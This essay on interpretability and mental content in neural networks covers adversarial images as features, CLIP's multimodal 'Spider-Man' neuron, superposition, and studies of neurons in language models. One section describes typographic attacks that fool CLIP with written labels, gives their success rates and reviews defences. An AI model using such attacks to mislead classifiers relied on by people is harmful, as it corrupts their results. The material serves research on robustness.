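Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed this to patterns in the pictures themselves. They call any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number a "feature". That is broader than a neuron or a direction, so this section uses "pattern" instead. When there are two classes, the label *y* is +1 for one and −1 for the other. A pattern is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, so its value tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after someone alters each picture, within a small limit, to make *y* × *f*(*x*) as low as possible.

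Suppose cats are labelled +1 and dogs −1. A measure of ear shape might average 0.8, and tiny changes to the pixels might lower it by at most 0.1, leaving 0.7. A faint texture might average 0.3, but tiny changes might lower it by 0.5, leaving −0.2. The texture helps sort ordinary pictures, but in altered ones it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish robust patterns like the ear shape from non-robust ones like the texture, so it rewards a network for using both.

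To test whether networks learn from such faint patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from adversarial images. For each picture in an existing training set, they chose a new class, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat", and stored it with that label. To a person, the result is a picture of a dog with the wrong label. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

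In one version, they gave each picture a random new label. In the other, the old class determined the new label, so that all the dogs, for instance, became "cats". A network that learned only the visible shapes from this second version would label every ordinary dog "cat" and get almost everything wrong. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

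| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures from reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered pictures, new labels determined by the old | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the random version, the alterations may also slightly change the robust patterns, and a network could learn from those changes. The second version rules out this possibility because its robust patterns point to the wrong class. The alterations must therefore have contained something that also occurs with cats in ordinary photographs.

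### A misrepresented dog or a detected pattern

The network's state could represent something distal, cats, or something more proximal, a faint pattern in the pixels that goes with cats. If an altered image of a dog activates the state, the network has made an error on the first reading, but on the second it has detected something that really is in the picture.

The second reading counts a pattern only if it is useful in ordinary pictures. Without that requirement, it would count every mistake as correct, as "cat, or fox in poor light" did, because any picture that fools the network contains some pixels that fooled it. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found that many adversarial images fail this requirement. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points. If an altered picture changed the copies' outputs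 too, they inferred that the alteration used a pattern in the data. They called an alteration that fooled only the original network an "adversarial bug", meaning a flaw specific to that network.

When they repeated the mislabelled training on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with determined ones. With alterations designed not to fool the copies, it fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give. After small random changes such as flipping and cropping, the attacked network gave about 86% of these altered images their original label, but it kept the false label for about 95% of ordinary adversarial images.

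The mixture depends on how much the attacker may change. With a limit of 3 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel, about 40% of the successful alterations hardly affected the copies. With a limit of 8 steps, the figure was 0.2%. A bug is an error on both readings, because it contains neither a cat nor a pattern that goes with cats. The readings still differ on the larger alterations, and the accuracies don't show which reading is right, since both sides accept that the pattern is present and that the animal is a dog.

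Some researchers doubt that the faint patterns count as features of the world. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as noise-like and proposes a harder test. If the patterns were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, not just the labels of one task.

### Useful patterns that are not in the scene

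Buckner thinks the debate has considered only two options, that the network has picked up noise or found a real signal. He adds a third, the artefact, which is useful for prediction but partly a product of the processing. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, carries information about the light's position and brightness, but there was no flare in the scene. On one of Buckner's cycling routes in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had auras nowhere else in the country, so having one perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, even though the aura was not a feature of the forest.

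Buckner's example from signal processing is closest to the question of content. Engineers can approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding smooth waves, but the sum overshoots next to the jump however many waves they add. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but is misleading about how high the signal goes, so whether it is an error depends on which of these someone reads from it. Buckner likewise holds that what counts as an artefact depends on one's purpose. The director J.J. Abrams wanted the lens flares in his *Star Trek* film, but a viewer who took one for a phaser beam would be mistaken.

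Buckner leaves open whether the faint patterns are artefacts. Some birds see real colour differences in plumage that are invisible to most people. To tell artefacts from real patterns, he suggests finding out which design choices produce a pattern, checking whether very different methods also find it, and testing whether altering it affects anything else. Treating a migraine, for example, has no effect on the forest. The copies that Crawford and colleagues trained provide only a weak version of the second check, because an artefact of their shared design or training method could appear in all of them. Ilyas and colleagues got similar results when they trained networks of other designs on their altered pictures, which is somewhat better evidence.

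He also argues that adversarial images usually have no true label, because someone made them only so that people and networks would label them differently. This seems right for the nonsense images that researchers generate from scratch. It is less convincing for an altered photograph of a dog, which still has a dog as its source.

### Proxies for concepts

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) rejects both readings of the altered dog. In his view, current networks have learned correlations between pixels and have no representations with content, so they can't represent anything correctly or incorrectly. He thinks they instead have functional concept proxies, structures that play the same causal role as a concept in every task in some set, but not in at least one task outside it. For instance, Bau and colleagues found units in an image generator that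 correlated with trees, and the more of these units they switched off, the fewer trees it drew.

Boge gives two reasons for calling such units mere proxies. The first is that the same kind of generator also had units that put greyish-violet smudges into its pictures of bedrooms, and he argues that nobody with a concept of a bed would connect beds with smudges. This is not decisive, since Buckner's vision connected a forest with a jagged shape, and he could still see the forest. The second reason is that very small changes can make a network fail. If a police officer didn't recognise a fugitive who had put on a trace of make-up, we would suspect a fault in the officer's ability to recognise people, rather than an alien concept of the fugitive.

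The definition also doesn't determine which of several rival contents a state has. The wolf classifier's state sorts the 20 training photographs just as a concept of wolves or a concept of snow would, so it is a proxy for both. This isn't a problem for Boge, who thinks there is no content to choose, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the state represents.

Boge distinguishes networks like the wolf classifier, which researchers call "Clever Hans" networks, from a harder case. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from his trainer, and the networks named after him use methods that stop working outside the training situation. An "Actually Smart Hans" would use patterns that hold widely but for which people have no concept, so a researcher might not have the right candidate content to test.

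### Concepts given by examples

Even when people have the concept, they need to specify it for a method, usually with pictures. In one technique, a researcher trains a probe to distinguish pictures that show a concept from random pictures, and treats the probe's direction as the direction for the concept.

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) objects that a set of examples underdetermines a concept's meaning. The examples are only part of the concept's extension (the things it applies to), and several concepts can share that part. Where people see a plane, a network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. If all the example wolves stood in snow, the technique might find a direction for snow, and the researcher would name it "wolf". Methods that match neurons against a fixed list of labels can also go wrong when the right label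 isn't on the list, since even the best match may then be incorrect.

Räz recommends using several methods that fail in different ways and testing them on artificial pictures with labels for parts, textures and whole objects. Such pictures could separate those two candidates because they can show a shiny tube without wings or a plane with a dull surface. They could not separate a plane from a complete set of plane parts joined together.

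### Editing one thing at a time

Researchers studying shortcuts, the easy cues that networks use in place of the intended ones, have recently run such tests by editing pictures. Editing helps partly because inspecting a network's evidence can fail. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) notes that networks may use cues people cannot notice, and that maps of the influential areas in a picture can change after small disturbances.

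In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), researchers trained classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They selected the training X-rays so that the view, the direction from which the X-ray was taken, predicted the diagnosis to varying degrees. They then generated a version of each test image with a different view. As the bias in the training set grew, performance declined gradually on the original images but fell towards chance on the edited ones. Accuracy on the original images did not show how much the classifiers relied on the view. Adding edited images to the training set reduced this reliance without making the classifiers worse at detecting effusion.

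A generated edit can mislead if it changes more than the researcher intended, and adversarial images show that the extra change might be invisible. The X-ray researchers therefore also compared the classifiers' outputs on control images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends making several different edits of each picture, because one edit may reveal only one of the cues a classifier uses.

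*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) comes closest to removing the snow. Its edits replace the rocks behind a lizard with grass, and add or remove a fireboat's jet of water, while leaving the lizard and the fireboat unchanged. The method also ranks possible cues without requiring anyone to specify them in advance. For a classifier of freight cars, it ranked rail tracks and graffiti second and third. In the fireboat test, the researchers had planted the water jet as a shortcut, and the classifier correctly labeled 98.8% of pictures with a jet and 93.4% of those without. After they corrected the classifier, these figures rose to 99.3% and 98.1%, so most of the gain was on pictures without a jet, where relying on the shortcut had caused errors.

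These edits can show that a classifier responds to the jet. Whether the jet counts as a shortcut depends on the task, because the jet is good evidence that a boat is fighting a fire but a poor guide to what type of boat it is.

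## The CLIP neuron that responds to spiders, Spider-Man and the word "spider"

The rival contents in the wolf classifier were two things in the same photograph, an animal and the snow behind it. For other units, the rivals are a thing, a picture of it and its written name. The best-known example is a neuron in CLIP, a system for matching images with text that OpenAI released in January 2021. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* calls it a "Spider-Man" neuron and reports that it responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic book hero.

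### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns text into a list of the same length. The dot product of the two lists measures how well the image and text match. OpenAI trained the networks on images from the internet and their captions. Each training step adjusts both networks on a batch of these pairs to make each image score higher with its own caption than with the others in the batch.

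Suppose a batch contains a photograph captioned "garden spider on my window", another captioned "sunset at the beach" and a film poster captioned "the new Spider-Man". The network isn't given labels for the objects in each image, and training rewards it for using anything in the first image that helps match it with the right caption. That could be the shape of the spider's legs or, if the photograph had been taken at a zoo, a sign with the word "spider" on it.

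A user can then turn CLIP into a classifier by writing one caption for each class, such as "an image of an iPod". The classifier outputs the class whose caption scores highest.

### What makes the neuron fire

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the image network on its own. They searched a large collection for the images that activated each neuron most, and generated new images to activate it as strongly as possible. They also turned English words into pictures of text and recorded which ones had the largest effect.

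The Spider-Man neuron is in the second-to-last layer. It responded to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic drawings and spider-themed icons, and to the written word "spider". It also responded to heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics. For comparison, a person-detecting neuron in an early version of Inception responded to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

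The researchers compared such neurons to cells that neuroscientists had reported in human brains in 2005. One of those cells responded to photographs and drawings of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name. Feucht and Bau (2024) note in *Neuron Interpretation* that one of the neuroscientists behind the 2005 work now doubts the comparison.

Looking only at the strongest responses can make a neuron seem more selective than it is. Goh and colleagues therefore collected about 650 images that activated a Donald Trump neuron to different degrees and sorted them by hand. More than 90% of the images with the highest activations were related to Trump. Photographs of his associates, such as Mike Pence, activated the neuron more weakly. The researchers note that this method shows what an image tends to contain when the neuron fires, but not how often the neuron fails to respond to an image of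 Trump. They did not publish such a breakdown for the Spider-Man neuron.

### The animal, the character, the word or the topic

Suppose the neuron fires at each of the four images in this table.

| Candidate content | Photograph of a spider | Drawing of Spider-Man | Drawing of a villain from the comics | The word "spider" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the animal | correct | error | error | error |
| the character | error | correct | error | error |
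| an image of either | correct | correct | error | error |
| the written word | error | error | error | correct |
| the animal, the character or the word | correct | correct | error | correct |
| the general topic | correct | correct | correct | correct |

CLIP's image network receives only images, so an ordinary photograph of a spider can't distinguish "spider" from "image of a spider". A drawing made from imagination can, because no spider was present when it was made. This comparison doesn't work for Spider-Man, because he doesn't exist and a photograph can only show an actor in a costume.

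Goh and colleagues generally favour the last row. They compare these neurons to the topic features that researchers expect in language models, which respond to a range of related words. The weaker response to Trump's associates fits this description, as does a yellow neuron that responds to the written words "banana" and "lemon" as well as to the colour.

A topic differs from a long disjunction because it excludes some responses in advance, whereas a disjunction can be extended to cover any unexpected response, as with the fox in poor light. Another CLIP neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which share their first letters but no obvious topic. If the neuron's content is a topic, at least one of these responses is an error, but if its content is a disjunction, all three can be correct. Goh and colleagues call neurons like this one "conjoined", and Cammarata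 later developed this idea, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, into the claim that neurons grow by branching.

The Spider-Man neuron may be a borderline case between representing one topic and representing two topics joined by "or", since real spiders have little to do with the comic book hero apart from his name and the emblem on his costume.

### An apple with a paper label

If written words activate these neurons so strongly, they might also change how CLIP classifies an object. Goh and colleagues tested this by putting false labels on household items, which they called a typographic attack. In the best-known case, CLIP correctly classified a Granny Smith apple. After the researchers attached a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty, according to the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research. People usually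 can't see the changes made to an adversarial image, but anyone can read this label.

The researchers also wrote words onto photographs automatically, eight times per picture. CLIP gave a photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it a probability of 95.5% for "iPod" and 0.2% for "meerkat". Writing "pizza" on a photograph of a chihuahua reduced the probability of "chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5% and gave "pizza" 83.7%. In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Miller Noever (2021) obtained a probability of more than 98% for "bee" from an apple labelled "bee".

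These percentages can make a small difference in scores look decisive, because CLIP multiplies the scores by a large constant before converting them into probabilities. If the constant is 100, scores of 0.30 for "iPod" and 0.25 for "Granny Smith" become 99.3% and 0.7%.

Attack text could work without naming the class. Goh and colleagues tested 1,000 photographs and found that "trash" changed the output to "waste container" in 95.4% of cases, "meow" changed it to "Siamese cat" in 46.5%, and three dollar signs changed it to "piggy bank" in 36.4%. "Meow" is neither a picture of a cat nor a name for one, so whatever it activates in CLIP is not just a detector for the written word "cat". Noever and Miller Noever found that "beetle" also changed the output to "bee", but this is weaker evidence because the words share their first three letters as well as a subject.

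Whether the labelled apple is an error depends on what the states behind the output "iPod" represent. CLIP has made an error if they represent the device or a picture of it, but not if they represent the written word. They are also correct if they represent the topic of iPods, because the picture concerns iPods as well as apples.

Rohin Shah, who edits the Alignment Newsletter, warned against saying that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod. He suggested that CLIP might register both the apple and the paper, but that the test made it choose a single class. A week later he reported that the writer Gwern Branwen had pointed him to evidence that better-worded captions make these attacks much less effective, and he concluded that CLIP does "know" the picture shows an apple with a piece of paper on it. Shah's argument is a good reason not to infer confusion from the output alone, but it doesn't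 settle what the "iPod" states represent. A network could register the apple correctly in one state while another state wrongly indicated an iPod.

### What the captions reward

*Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* attributes the strong influence of text in images on models like CLIP to captions that repeat that text instead of describing what the image shows. If a photograph of a shop window includes a poster for iPods, its caption may mention iPods even if no iPod is visible. Training on such pairs rewards the model for responding to a topic whether the image depicts it or only contains words about it.

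On Millikan's theory, what a neuron represents also depends on how later parts of the network use it. In CLIP, they use it to score captions. Goh and colleagues showed this for neurons that respond to emotions. When they gave the network a blank image and artificially raised one neuron's activation, the score for the corresponding emotion word went up. A single activation also doesn't indicate whether a picture or a word produced it, so the later steps treat the two alike. This is evidence that the Spider-Man neuron represents the topic or the disjunction rather than the animal.

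However, the training does not make every response to a label correct. A batch might contain the labelled apple, captioned "my lunch, a Granny Smith", and a photograph of a real iPod, captioned "my new iPod". If the apple scores higher with the second caption, the training counts that as a mistake and adjusts the network. If the apple's own caption had been "does this fool anyone? #ipod", the same response might have helped. A neuron can therefore respond correctly to the topic while the network as a whole matches the image to the wrong caption. Someone who wants to sort photographs by the objects in them applies a stricter standard, but OpenAI didn't train CLIP to meet it.

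The captions also fit another account, in which the state represents the device and the word is only a sign of it. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) note in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* that text on products, signs and labels often appears next to the thing it names. A network could use a label as evidence of an iPod, just as a frog might learn to use a buzz as evidence of a fly. The response to the labelled apple would then be an ordinary error caused by a misleading sign. Labels are good evidence when they are true. The Alignment Newsletter reports a test by Stanislav Fort in which adding a sticker with the correct class name to every test picture in CIFAR-10 raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%.

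If a model uses text as evidence about objects, it should rely on text less when the text is less reliable. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested six newer vision-language models on questions about images, in cases where the image and text disagreed. The models gave more weight to more reliable cues, but they adjusted only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would, and many answers copied the text. The adjustment would be expected if the models use text as evidence, but the copying is harder to explain that way.

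### Separating written words from pictured objects

Materzyńska and her co-authors found that CLIP's image network partly connects a written word with the thing it names. Using only the image network, they matched photographs of places with pictures of the right place name, out of 365 names, in 15.6% of cases, compared with less than 0.3% by chance. But the network could also match pictures of nonsense strings with the same strings as typed text, choosing correctly from 20,000 about 62% of the time, so it can distinguish strings of letters that have no meaning and name no object.

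They then trained two filters for CLIP's list of 512 numbers, each of which keeps some directions and discards the rest. The "forget to spell" filter was meant to preserve information about objects, and the "learn to spell" filter was meant to preserve information about written words.

| Version of CLIP | Names the object in an ordinary photograph | Names the object when a word is written over it | Matches a picture of a word with the typed word |
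|---|---|---|---|
| original | 56.7% | 33.0% | 76.3% |
| "forget to spell" | 50.4% | 40.6% | 1.4% |
| "learn to spell" | 0.2% | 0.1% | 91.9% |

The "forget to spell" filter raised CLIP's accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of real objects with false labels. The filter also made CLIP somewhat worse at recognising objects in ordinary photographs, so the separation was imperfect.

Later researchers looked for the parts of the network that bring in information about written text. They studied newer versions of CLIP that divide an image into patches and use components called attention heads to gather information from the patches into a summary. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote a false class name on each photograph and trained some probes to identify the object and others to identify the word. Information about the object built up gradually from layer to layer,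 but information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the probes identified the word with more than 99% accuracy in every model.

Hufe and colleagues then ranked the heads by how much they drew on the patches containing text, and removed the contributions of those near the top, at most about a tenth of all the heads. This raised accuracy on photographs with false labels by up to 22% and lowered it on ordinary photographs by less than 1%.

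The most detailed separation so far comes from Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, who learned a separate dictionary of features for each attention head. Some features responded to images that looked alike, such as pictures of Siamese cats, and others to images that shared little except similar text, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Some heads had mostly one kind of feature, but the researchers left intermediate heads unclassified. Redirecting the text heads' attention away from the image patches improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by about 1% or less.

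The attack remains a problem despite these defences. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots that use CLIP, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which false labels reduced accuracy by 26% on average.

The experiments show that CLIP doesn't have only a single content covering both a thing and its name, because removing its response to the word "iPod" didn't remove its ability to recognise an iPod. CLIP also keeps information about an apple when the apple has a label on it, since accuracy on the real object recovers once the text is suppressed. A researcher can therefore say that one part of CLIP carries information about the written word and another about the object, and can test each claim separately.

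Findings about CLIP's attention heads apply less to the Spider-Man neuron, which belongs to an older design without attention heads in most of its layers. Suppose someone blocked the route by which text reaches this neuron, and it then stayed silent at the word "spider" but still fired at spiders and Spider-Man. This would show that the neuron has separate routes for words and pictures. Someone who thinks the neuron represents a single topic could say that both routes lead to that topic, while someone who thinks it represents a disjunction could say that each route supplies one part of the disjunction.

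## The neuron that responds to cat faces and cars

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a neuron in InceptionV1, an early version of Google's Inception classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. The things that activate it seem to have much less in common than those that activate the Spider-Man neuron, which at least share a name.

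A car's headlights look a little like eyes, so the neuron might be responding to something that cats and cars share. To check, researchers generated images that activated it as strongly as possible. These contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron responds to each of these separately, "not some subtle shared feature".

A neuron can respond to different things through separate pathways without being polysemantic. Another InceptionV1 neuron responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face. The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads along two pathways that suppress each other, and this neuron combines the results. Olah and colleagues count it as a genuine feature with several facets. The term "dog's head" covers both orientations, whereas English has no equally natural term that covers cat faces, cat legs and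 car fronts.

### One content, several or none

Suppose the neuron fires at the front of a car, so the later layers raise the score for "tabby cat". Whether the neuron's firing is itself an error depends on how we describe its content.

The neuron might have a single disjunctive content, "cat face, cat leg or car front". In that case its response to a car is correct, and the mistake happens later. The content "cat or fox" looked suspicious earlier because a fox in poor light activates the unit by resembling a cat. Cars don't activate this neuron by resembling cats, so those responses are harder to dismiss as false alarms.

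Alternatively, the neuron might be ambiguous, like the word "bat", which sometimes means an animal and sometimes a piece of sports equipment. Something then has to determine which content the neuron has on each occasion. If the cause of its activation determines this, the neuron meant "car" here and was correct, but then it could never be wrong, as on the simplest causal theory. If the later layers determine it, the neuron meant "cat" and was wrong.

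Alternatively, the neuron may have no content of its own because it is the wrong unit to interpret. The letter "a" occurs in both "cat" and "car", but it does not mean "cat or car". On this view, patterns across several neurons have content, and the neuron is only part of those patterns.

Olah and colleagues favoured an explanation of this last kind. They also had a practical reason to look for better units. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the connection stands for 25 possible relations, which a researcher can't examine one at a time.

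### Two features in one number

Olah and colleagues explained the neuron that responds to cat faces and cars by pointing to another part of InceptionV1. One layer there has a neuron that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, several neurons that mostly detect dogs also respond to cars, and no neuron is devoted to cars. They called this superposition, and argued that a later layer could still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

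In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can learn to do this. They trained each network to compress a list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuild the original list. In the simplest case, the network stores two features in one number. It can store the first as positive and the second as negative, giving *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. It then rebuilds the first feature by taking *h* and replacing any negative value with zero, and the second by doing the same with −*h*.

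| First feature | Second feature | Stored number | First feature, rebuilt | Second feature, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method recovers the values exactly when only one feature is active. Without the clipping, the first row would give the second feature a value of −0.8 instead of 0, and Elhage and colleagues found that networks without clipping never gain by storing more features than they have numbers. When both features are active, they partly or completely cancel. In the last row they cancel completely, so the stored number is the same as if neither were present.

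Sharing one number between two features works well only if the features are rare. If each is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active in one input in 10,000. If an active feature is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, the average squared error from sharing the number is about 1/30,000. Keeping the first feature and dropping the second would give an error about 100 times as large. If each feature were active in half the inputs, both would be active in a quarter of them, and sharing would have a far smaller advantage.

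Having more features in the data than neurons in the layer doesn't guarantee superposition, because a network can also leave features out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same model, points out that the features a network represents can keep separate directions as long as they don't outnumber the neurons.

The example of dogs and cars needs several neurons. Suppose three neurons each respond to a different breed of dog, and also to cars. A picture of the first breed produces activations of (5, 0, 0), and a picture of a car produces (3, 3, 3). A later neuron can detect the car by adding the three activations, subtracting 6 and clipping, which gives 3 for the car and 0 for the dog. Another can detect the first breed by subtracting the second and third activations from the first and clipping, which gives 5 for the dog and 0 for the car. If both are in the picture, the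 activations are (8, 3, 3), so the car reading rises from 3 to 8 and the dog reading falls from 5 to 2.

Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons may also have causes other than superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work showing that they can arise incidentally, from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activity, even when there are enough neurons.

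### When later layers can tell the features apart

If later layers recover the dog and the car as in the example, we have little reason to give any of the three neurons a disjunctive content. One combination of activations represents "car", another represents "dog of the first breed", and each neuron contributes to both. This supports the view that the single neuron is the wrong unit to assign content to.

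Superposition also produces clear cases of misrepresentation. In the third row of the table, the network interprets 0.2 as a weak first feature and no second feature, although both are strongly present. This is an error by the training objective, because the rebuilt list doesn't match the original. If the stored number meant "first feature or second feature", it would be correct here, so that interpretation can't account for the error.

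The disjunctive reading is stronger if the later layers cannot separate the features. Suppose they receive only the cat-and-car neuron's activation, which is 5 for both a cat's face and a car, so they treat the two alike. On a theory like Millikan's, the content then depends on what has to be true for their use of the activation to succeed. If the neuron feeds a label such as "not a landscape", the label is correct for both cats and cars, and a disjunctive content is reasonable. If it feeds the label "animal", success requires an animal, so firing at the car is an error.

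In an intermediate case, a researcher can separate the features with a probe but the network never does, so the layer carries information about cars that no later part of the network uses. According to a later account by one of the discoverers, this may be true of the information about cars in the dog neurons.

### The evidence reconsidered

In October 2026, Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence. He and Chris Olah found the car circuit in 2019 and assumed that later neurons recovered the car from the combination of dog neurons. He now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination. The car circuit was their only example of this kind, and he knows of no other published example with the right structure. If he is right, the combination has no consumer, so a theory that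 relies on use gives no reason to say that it represents a car.

He blames InceptionV1's confusing late layers on its architecture and on weak tools for studying it. When he trained a network of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger networks had several neurons, each for a specific kind.

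This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons does not force a network to combine unrelated things. It is less informative about what the neurons in the original network represented, since they responded to mixtures whatever the reason. Cammarata interprets those neurons using the idea that neurons grow by branching. When he retrained the original architecture and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, he found that they began responding to things close to what they already detected. His clearest example comes from a language model, where a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

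Each step in this chain is natural, but the two ends seem unrelated to anyone who doesn't know the steps between them. This makes the idea easy to apply too broadly, since a patient observer could probably construct a chain from cats to cars. Tracking a neuron during training helps guard against this by showing whether the intermediate steps happened, and in what order.

Cammarata also gives rough estimates for Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. A neuron in this kind of model can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and he counts these two "poles" separately. About 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

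Some of the difference comes from how one counts. The toy neuron that stores one feature as positive and another as negative would have two clean poles, although it is the textbook case of superposition. Counting each pole separately is reasonable if the question is how many contents the later layers can distinguish, since they can tell positive from negative, but it does not show that each neuron has only one content.

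### How much depends on the strongest activations

Language models of this kind are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The neurons are in a part of each layer called the multilayer perceptron (MLP). An MLP neuron computes its activation from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation, and adds the result to the stream. If its fixed list is (0.5, −1) and its activation is 4, it adds (2, −4). If its activation is −4, it adds (−2, 4).

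Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether such neurons are useful units in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in a layer into groups called experts and sends each token to only some of them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero for each token, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a neuron's strongest activations matter most, and that a description of the neuron can leave out many of the weak responses that make neurons look confusing.

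Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later neurons used it, and grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the others, and the rest had only a few important modes. For instance, a neuron for Colorado had a rare mode for tornadoes, apparently because "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same letters. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

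Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested what could be predicted from it. A second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. In another test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that simulation could have repaired. Models could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

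The 95% figure is of limited use for choosing between rival contents. Random text seldom mentions Colorado, the Rocky Mountains or the word "Colorado", so descriptions based on any of the three might do well. Texts chosen to separate them would be a harder test. In a related objection, testingthewaters (2026) asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* what texts the results came from, and suggests tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

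The sparsity result also came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, had to keep when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. In each of the four families without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the other three families, the number rose by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

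The study also found that Goodfire's figure left out an expert that is active for every token. Including it raises the share the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18% under Goodfire's rule, or to 12% under a single ranking of all the neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how tokens were sorted between experts. A neuron looks selective if it receives only a narrow range of tokens, even if it would respond to many others.

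Needing hundreds of thousands of neurons makes a model harder to study, but it doesn't show that any of them has several meanings. Sparsity doesn't settle how many meanings a neuron has either, since a neuron could fire rarely and still respond to both cats and cars. It is more relevant to compare neurons with other units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features that sparse autoencoders learn. For AlexNet, an older image classifier, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons were less complete and harder to understand than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. The best unit may therefore differ between networks.

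### A neuron that adds "John"

All these studies begin at least partly with what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, adds "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by what activates it, but it adds the same name in both cases.

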